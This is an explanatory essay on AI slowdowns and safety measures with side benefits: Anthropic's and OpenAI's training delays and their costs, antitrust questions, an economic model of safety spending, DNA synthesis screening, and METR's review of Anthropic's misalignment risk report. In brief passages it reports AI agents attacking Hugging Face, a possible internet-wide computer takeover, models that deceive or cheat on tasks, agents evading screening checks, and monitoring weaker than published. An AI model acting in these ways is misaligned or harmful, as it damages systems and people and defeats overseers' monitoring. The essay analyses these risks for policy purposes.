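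Later evidence from Anthropic supported him. METR examined the company's internal data between August and October and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that about 80% of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working alone. Faster progress on well-specified tasks does not necessarily mean progress is as fast on messier work.

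Amodei's other reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults might take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought every frontier developer should behave as if the incident had happened to it.

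He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. The models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

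This argument depends on the risk being real. Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so if the danger were imaginary, a slowdown would delay treatments for no benefit. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Someone who accepts even the lower figure can easily favour a slowdown, but someone who puts the chance near zero would need very large co-benefits to justify one.

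Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice any company's commercial advantage. If every company waits three months, none of them falls behind the others. That removes one large drawback, but customers still wait three months for better products, and the companies still wait for the revenue.

His plan had three parts. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments' help where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. A letter that Fortune (2026) reported in July had already asked the US government to support international work on this, because the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier.

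Altman, Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's proposal. Ten days after publishing it, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS, the company said its call for a slower pace was largely about models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected soon, and not about current models. This distinction is consistent with Amodei's first reason for slowing down, and it also let Anthropic keep selling new models while calling for restraint.

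### What the companies held back

On 30 November, Amodei described several steps Anthropic was taking without a law or an agreement with its rivals. The best known was a delay from November to January in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of building a model. Anthropic would use the time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the new model. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

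Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety research. Amodei called the wait an experiment and wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The wait gives staff time to find problems before a new model can affect its successor. Two weeks may be enough to notice that a model often cheats on its tasks, but probably not to notice bad behavior that occurs only in rare circumstances. The two kinds of research are also hard to separate, since a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning can make the model both safer and more capable. Anthropic currently decides which kind a project is.

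OpenAI had also been slowing down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company strengthened its research environments and expanded its monitoring during its first pause. In September, it stopped the rollout of a new model after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

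| Developer | What it held back | When, or for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public release of a Mythos-class model | February to June |
| Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks in August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | On hold after the August pause |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | September |
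| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Rollout halted on 28 September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November |
| Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until its misuse filters improve |

Some ways of slowing development overlap, and their effects differ. A pause in releases protects the public from misuse but lets the company keep using the model internally. A pause in training also delays the company's own use of the model. Anthropic has also held back one advanced model from full internal use to test it further and improve monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

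Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

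OpenAI wants to use perplexity as the main measure of capability, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, or pieces of words, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came in position *i*, and the sum covers all *N* positions. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A model that gives each a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, so lower is better.

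Developers can track perplexity as a model trains, without waiting to see what products the model makes possible. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, and that the company didn't propose an initial limit, a verifier or a penalty. OpenAI would rely on standards that developers agree on among themselves, while Amodei wants a law that lets regulators block a model's training.

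### What six weeks costs

Anthropic's prospectus gives good reasons to think delays are expensive. The company told investors that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long contract, so they can leave quickly if a rival has a better model.

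Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. If revenue kept growing at this rate, all the growth came from new models and the delay postponed all of it by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay (six weeks is 6/13 of a quarter, and 1/1.47^(6/13) is about 0.84). As a rough estimate, the loss would be about $2.8 billion on quarterly revenue of $17 billion.

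The actual loss is probably much smaller. Anthropic can keep improving and selling the models it has already trained, it is continuing research on a smaller scale, and it may make up some of the time later. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI were each releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks.

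The earlier delay to Mythos may have set Anthropic back more commercially. In October, Amodei wrote that holding the model back from February to June had probably used up much of a lead of several months. That delay is better evidence than the November one that Anthropic will sometimes give up a commercial advantage for safety, although selected organisations could use the model from April.

Part of the November announcement was already known. In October, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of a new model by more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property. In the prospectus, Anthropic presented the delay as a risk to revenue and to its competitive position. Amodei later described what was probably the same delay as a step towards a safer industry.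 The two descriptions are compatible, but they should be counted as one delay.

Anthropic has committed to keeping each new model out of capability research for 14 days. Though the wait is short, it directly affects the company's plans. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Under that plan, a wait of 60 to 90 days could badly hurt a company acting alone.

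Anthropic has unusual freedom to accept such losses. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company set up by Anthropic's founders controls 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. Investors who dislike a delay can sell their shares but would struggle to force the founders to end it.

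### What a slowdown might gain

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. The German-language *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) estimated that the company's market value increased by around $190 billion, dozens of times the $2.8 billion in the calculation above. If the delay caused even a tenth of that rise, shareholders gained more from it than it cost them.

But investors had several other reasons to buy the shares that day. Funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy them because MSCI was adding Anthropic at the close of trading. Investors were also speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations, and had heard that Anthropic would soon make an announcement about encryption. The price had already risen on the two previous trading days. At most, the rise is evidence that investors didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

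Investors had reacted differently in September, when AI shares fell sharply after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. They might welcome caution at one company but fear slower growth across the industry. Two events are far too few to establish this, and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in September.

Critics were calling the warnings advertising well before the listing. In June, the AI researcher Gary Marcus described both companies' talk of slowing down as "pre-IPO marketing" meant to address a public backlash. Anthropic filed its first listing papers that month, which gives his view some support. But by 30 November the company had raised $81 billion, so it no longer needed the announcement to sell the offering, though it still had investors to please.

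OpenAI could present its delayed stock listing as a sacrifice for safety. Altman said in September that safety concerns made it a bad time to go public and that OpenAI no longer planned to do so in 2026. But the company had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, so the decision may have cost it little. Its pauses in training are better evidence of a sacrifice, though OpenAI has not said how much they cost.

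A slowdown might also save capital. If all the leading developers trained new models less often, they could buy fewer chips each year. The savings could be large over several years, but they can't explain a six-week delay at one company. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reported that it also had more than $500 billion in spending commitments for the coming years. Delaying one training run until January doesn't reduce those commitments. Anthropic can use some of the computing power for customers or other research in the meantime, which makes the delay less expensive but doesn't save the company money overall.

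The suspicion that safety rules would shut out rivals is more serious. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of frightening people into supporting rules that would sideline its competitors, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Tech Trenches makes the case in more detail. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the same tests, evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic, with far less money to pay for them.

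The effect on competition would depend on the rule. Tests that cost every developer the same amount favour the largest companies. A limit that stops the most capable model until its safeguards improve sets the leader back most, because its competitors can keep going. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. An agreement that slowed every company equally could preserve that lead.

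Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched its public proposals. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress in October would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of disaster. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on AI safety. After the draft became public, a member of Anthropic's policy team said the company would revise the part about state rules. In his November essay, Amodei proposed broader powers to block models and said states should be free to go further than the federal government in most areas.

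Self-interest can also favour stricter rules. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and new regulation that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The company therefore has a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. This helps explain why it wants a law, but not why it would wait while its rivals continued, since its own delay would not prevent an accident at Meta or xAI.

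### Trump, China and the antitrust suit

President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He later brought the companies together for the White House accord but still refused to limit AI development. Chinese state media opposed the idea for almost the opposite reason. The *Global Times*, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

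Neither the US nor the Chinese government saw a co-benefit of slowing down large enough to outweigh the risk to its competitive position. Trump feared that a slowdown would let China win, while the *Global Times* feared that it would keep the US ahead. Amodei had given China some reason for suspicion because he wanted to cooperate on safety while keeping the export controls on advanced chips. The two countries have since taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which helps both without requiring either to slow down.

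Companies that try to coordinate without governments may break competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow legal waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman thought safety work didn't have to wait for one.

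Companies that support the same policy in public have not necessarily made an agreement, and the subscribers would have to show that they did. But the complaint raises a problem with defending a joint slowdown by its benefits to the companies. Customers normally lose when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, and courts have reason to be suspicious if the companies also save money or keep out newcomers. The benefits that help persuade shareholders to accept a slowdown could therefore make it harder to defend in court.

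Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might let companies share safety findings and agree on tests, but it would probably help less with an agreement to train models more slowly, which costs them the most.

### Telling restraint from good business

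A delay reduces the risk by the same amount whether it makes or loses money. The motive still matters because it affects what happens when waiting stops being profitable. An outsider can't see Amodei's motives, but some kinds of behaviour are hard to explain by a desire for profit.

A long delay that rivals did not match would reveal the most about Anthropic's motives. If Anthropic has a three-month lead, a six-week delay uses half of it, while a six-month delay leaves the company three months behind. If it kept waiting after OpenAI or Google had released a clearly better model, while customers left and the share price fell, that would be strong evidence that it was putting safety first. If it waited only when the others did, the delay could still be sincere, but it could also be explained by a wish to avoid an expensive race.

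A company's choice of which products to delay also matters. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and then announced a delay to a model that customers had never seen. Holding back finished models costs more in the short term. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described such setbacks as "costly delays". This evidence would be stronger if Anthropic said how long it had held back each model and roughly how much revenue it had given up.

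Outsiders would also need to check that the delay had happened. They never saw the original November schedule and may not know when pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides whether its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining. The embedded evaluators could confirm the dates, record which projects used a new model during its first 14 days and publish their findings. OpenAI would also benefit from verification, since it complains of making safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

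The next test comes in January, because Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if the safety work is not ready.

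## Why the no-regrets test falls short when the risk is large

Whether Anthropic should extend its delay in January depends mostly on how dangerous its next model could be. The no-regrets test doesn't include that danger. It compares the drawbacks of waiting with gains such as better security and more reliable products, so its result is the same whether the model is harmless or could cause a disaster.

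### Three measures and two sizes of risk

Suppose a government is considering three safety measures, A, B and C. The numbers in the table are invented and can be read as millions of dollars. The expected loss is the damage a catastrophe would do, multiplied by its probability. The last two columns show a measure's co-benefits plus the loss it prevents, minus its cost.

| Measure | Cost | Co-benefits | Share of expected loss removed | Net gain if the expected loss is 50 | Net gain if it is 5,000 |
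|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 1% | 5.5 | 55 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 10% | −15 | 480 |
| C | 200 | 10 | 40% | −170 | 1,810 |

Only A passes the no-regrets test, because only A's co-benefits cover its cost. If the expected loss is 50, adopting only A is the right choice, since B would prevent a loss of 5 and C a loss of 20. If the expected loss is 5,000, B would prevent 500 and C 2,000, so the government should adopt all three, but only A would still pass the test. A government that follows the test would then gain 55, miss a further gain of 2,290 and leave 99% of the expected loss in place.

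Nobody knows the expected loss, but the government doesn't need an exact figure. B is worth its cost if the expected loss is above 200, and C if it is above 475. A minister who thinks the warnings are probably wrong can therefore still have good reason to pay for more than A. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right and the figure is 50, and a 10% chance that it is 5,000. The average is 545, so all three measures are worth buying. If the minister gives the higher figure only a 5% chance, the average falls to about 298, and B is still worth buying but C is not.

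### Jones's estimate of what to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2025), starts from the size of the risk instead. US agencies that write safety rules value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

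His basic formula for the share of GDP, *s*, that a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*.

Here δ is the risk, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life worth $10 million gives a *V* of about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, and the country should spend about 1.8% of GDP. Jones considers these cautious values.

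In his fuller model, a single danger arrives after ten years and has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%.

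Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, drawing the initial risk from between 0% and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. He gave no weight to future generations. He also assumed the spending had no co-benefits, so it would have failed a no-regrets test in every run, including those where the risk was highest.

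The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption about how much safety the money would buy. Jones assumed that spending one year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99% of the avoidable risk, with every value equally likely. If most of the extra money would go to useless research, the case for spending it largely disappears. He also assumed that people will develop AI regardless, so the result doesn't show whether slowing it down would be worthwhile. In an earlier paper on that choice, he found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

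Actual spending seems to be far below what most of the runs support. A forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, put global spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. Jones's 1% of US GDP is around $290 billion, or about 2,900 times as much. The 2024 figure is old and may miss much of what developers spend on safety internally. But even if the true total were $10 billion, it would be only about 3% of Jones's amount.

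A reader of the post objected that some charities in poor countries save a life for around $5,000, 2,000 times less than $10 million. This is a good reason to compare AI safety with other ways of saving lives. But the US government already uses the $10 million figure for rules on road safety and pollution, and Jones was asking what follows if it treats AI the same way.

### Two decades of voluntary DNA screening

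Even a cheap safety measure may not be adopted. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies, and someone who wanted to engineer a pandemic virus would almost certainly need to buy some too. In gene-synthesis screening, the supplier checks who the customer is and compares each order with the DNA of dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), microbiologists spent $300,000 building the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002, while the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

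*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the early 2000s. In 2006 a Guardian reporter showed how patchy the screening was by ordering a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London. That December, a US government advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and a rule that federally funded scientists use only suppliers that comply. Officials instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010, partly because it was easier to update and needed no new regulatory system.

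Checking the DNA sequence is now cheap because suppliers can use free software. Checking the customer costs more, since someone may have to look up a scientist's publications and employer. IFP cites a study that put the cost of checking a customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

A British analysis found that mandatory screening would produce £3.50 of benefits for every £1 spent, for a net gain of £150 million a year, which implies an annual cost of about £60 million. The no-regrets test leaves out these benefits because they come from preventing pandemics and other biological disasters. A measure can therefore fail the test even if it is cheap and a good investment for society.

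DNA suppliers have little reason to pay even a small amount for screening. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, and if someone did, investigators might be unable to trace the DNA to its supplier. Almost all the benefit of preventing an attack goes to other people. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes from experience at a DNA supplier that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A supplier that screens may therefore lose sales to competitors that don't.

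The same problem affects AI developers. Anthropic, for example, bears most of the cost of a six-week delay, while everyone shares whatever safety it brings. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies underinvest in preparing for AI emergencies because the benefits are spread widely and the costs fall on those who slow down or keep resources in reserve. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted everyone to cooperate.

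Still, voluntary screening has achieved a lot. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) report in *Competitive Compliance* an expert estimate that only about 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Some suppliers screen out of concern about misuse, and some to protect their reputations or keep customers with federal grants.

The share of companies that screen orders may be much lower than the share of orders that are screened. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, found that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had publicly identifiable screening. Large companies handle most orders, but an attacker can choose a small company. IFP's researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office without being asked any questions.

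IFP modelled how an attacker would respond as more companies screened. Raising the share that screen from 10% to 20% made almost no difference, because the attacker could easily use a company that didn't. The benefits grew quickly once the share passed 50% to 60%, and IFP recommends a target of 80%. If this is right, a company deciding on its own whether to screen may see almost no benefit to itself or to the public, even though screening by most of the industry would be very valuable.

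Trying to give suppliers a private benefit can weaken the protection. A public list of companies that screen would give them good publicity, but IFP warns that attackers could also use it to see which companies to avoid. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars had the transmitter.

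### The law on DNA screening in late 2026

The US government moved from guidance to a funding condition in 2024, when it told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. The policy takes full effect in October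 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board recommended tying federal funding to screening.

A screening requirement tied to federal funding does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to privately funded customers has little reason to screen. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier in the US market, and hopes it will pass early in the next Congress.

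Other governments are still working on rules for synthesis screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) expect the European Union to adopt a proposed law in 2027, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. New Zealand's bill has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Britain's published guidance is voluntary.

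### Cheaper versions and fading support

A company that adopts a safety measure for its other benefits will usually stop at the version that provides them. Anthropic, for example, plans to protect its most dangerous models at least as well as ASL-3 requires, while recommending the more expensive SL4 for the industry as a whole. InstructGPT's early training made it good at following instructions, even when a user asked for tips on shoplifting. Governments do this too. The US agency that tests AI models kept its work on weapons and hacking, which fitted a national security agenda, but its published priorities no longer included loss of control.

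In 2009, two large DNA suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed checking orders automatically against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which would be continually updated. This was faster and cheaper, but less thorough, than having human experts examine suspicious orders, as other companies were planning to do. According to Epstein and colleagues, critics called the proposal less effective than what many companies were already doing, and its supporters dropped it within months. Pressure from others in an industry can keep a standard from falling, at least when they can see the alternatives and understand how they differ.

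Support for a safety measure can also fade when its co-benefit does. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. If the US government dropped the grant condition, the supplier would lose that reason to pay for the tool, even if the danger had grown. The new American policy is also vulnerable because a future president can change it and the testing depends on funding from Congress.

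Changes in the market can have a similar effect. NTI points out that as DNA gets cheaper, the fixed cost of screening takes up a larger share of a supplier's income. Cheaper DNA also makes an attack more affordable, so voluntary screening comes under financial pressure just when it matters more.

Some measures pass the no-regrets test because people were going to take them anyway. That was true of most of the 1992 US climate plan. Winter and Bullock, who support the state AI transparency laws, acknowledge that it is largely true of those laws too.

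Hovde and colleagues similarly argue for mandatory DNA screening on the grounds that it would add little to the costs of the many companies that already screen for federally funded customers. By the same reasoning, it would add little safety at those companies. The small addition could still be worth a lot because, if IFP's model is right, bringing in the last suppliers needed to reach 80% would reduce the risk far more than bringing in the first few did.

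### When safety measures encourage more risk

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a serious accident, and a new technique halves that chance. If the developer still releases ten models, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.1 a year to 0.05. If the technique makes the developer confident enough to release 30, the number rises to 0.15, even though each model is safer.

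Anthropic's filters influenced a decision of this kind, the public release of Fable 5. The model is safer with filters than without them, but whether a public release with filters was safer than a restricted one, like that of Mythos Preview, depends on how well the filters work.

A no-regrets argument can hide this problem because it counts the extra release as a benefit. The filters' co-benefits include the revenue from Fable 5 and the useful things people do with the model. These gains are real, but they come from exposing more people to a powerful model, so the calculation also has to include any increase in risk.

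The effect can be small. In the Michigan home-insulation experiment, families with cheaper heating kept their homes barely any warmer. Developers have a stronger incentive to respond than those families did, because every release brings in revenue. But Fable 5 is only one example, and the filters were not the only reason Anthropic released it.

### The case for starting with co-benefits

Co-benefits still matter because they can bring together people who disagree about the size of the risk. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA synthesis screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and the heads of American DNA companies among the other signatories.

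The signatories could have had different reasons for signing. Hovde and colleagues argue that mandatory screening would protect careful American companies from cheaper foreign rivals and create a market for screening technology. A scientist might just want clear rules. Suppliers and researchers told Hovde's team that the biggest burden of screening was not knowing what counted as adequate. Suppliers could not tell whether they were spending too much, and scientists could not tell which orders would be delayed.

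Some of these reasons should make legislators cautious. Mehta and Hopkins warn that a mandate could protect large suppliers from competition, because they can cope with new rules more easily than small ones. Hovde and colleagues think this is unlikely, because free screening tools exist and small suppliers mostly compete on difficult, specialised products, for which screening is a small part of the cost. Their argument is fairly convincing, provided the rules don't require human checks that only a large company can afford.

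The essay *AI Could Break Things* applies the co-benefit argument more widely. It recommends broad-spectrum vaccines and testing sewage for new viruses, which would help against both natural and engineered pandemics. It also suggests stricter checks before a mobile company moves a customer's number to a new SIM card, because attackers steal numbers this way to receive security codes. These measures reduce harm from AI without slowing its development, so people who disagree about AI can support them. But the essay says it is unclear whether anyone can fully solve newer problems such as loss of control.

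Another argument is that costs fall, so a measure that fails the test today may pass it later, as Anthropic's filters may have done. The cost of checking DNA customers is also falling, and Hovde and colleagues expect a mandate to reduce costs further, because researchers with better screening methods struggle to attract investors while future rules are uncertain. In that case, someone has to adopt the measure before it becomes cheap, as with solar panels.

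Early measures also teach institutions how to do harder things later. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) write for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, they argue that screening is teaching governments and companies how to check customers, set international standards and build tools that businesses will use. They expect these skills to help with other dangerous technologies, and Sentinel is starting a programme on automated laboratories and companies that do biological research for hire.

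Those skills may matter even if screening becomes less useful. Scientists have found new ways to assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA, which suppliers may not screen, and AI agents may be able to evade many current checks. Joshua and colleagues are working on responses to both, and say they would make screening a lower priority if it stopped working. A company that screens mainly for the publicity might keep doing it anyway, because customers would probably not notice that the protection had weakened.

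The most ambitious defence is that cheap measures prepare a government for many possible futures. Winter and Bullock call this "radical optionality". They would avoid strict regulation of AI for now but start building the government's expertise, information and legal powers, because hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They want companies to report to the government on their most advanced models. They say a Biden administration proposal for such reports would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

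Preparing for a measure can be worthwhile even when adopting it now is too expensive. The minister who thought there was a 5% chance that the expected loss was 5,000 found C too expensive, but could pay for preparations now and adopt C only if the danger proves to be large. Suppose C would then prevent a loss of 2,000 if the government is ready, but only 1,000 if it has to start from nothing. Being ready would be worth an extra 1,000, and a 5% chance of that is worth 50. The minister should therefore be willing to pay up to 50 for the preparations, even though there is a 95% chance that they will never be needed.

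Winter and Bullock use the same odds and argue that a 95% chance of wasting the money would not be a good reason to refuse to spend it. They accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled, so their policy resembles insurance more than a no-regrets measure. It also depends on the government acting when needed. A testing agency can warn that a model is dangerous, but it can't stop a release without the legal power.

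### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has adopted many of the measures that supporters justify by their other benefits, including strong security, misuse filters and training that makes its models more reliable. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" previously.

In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, the evaluation group METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, as Anthropic had said. But METR thought this was mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples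 left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic has released more capable models since July. If METR is right, each one weakens the main reason the risk is low, even if the company keeps all its safeguards.
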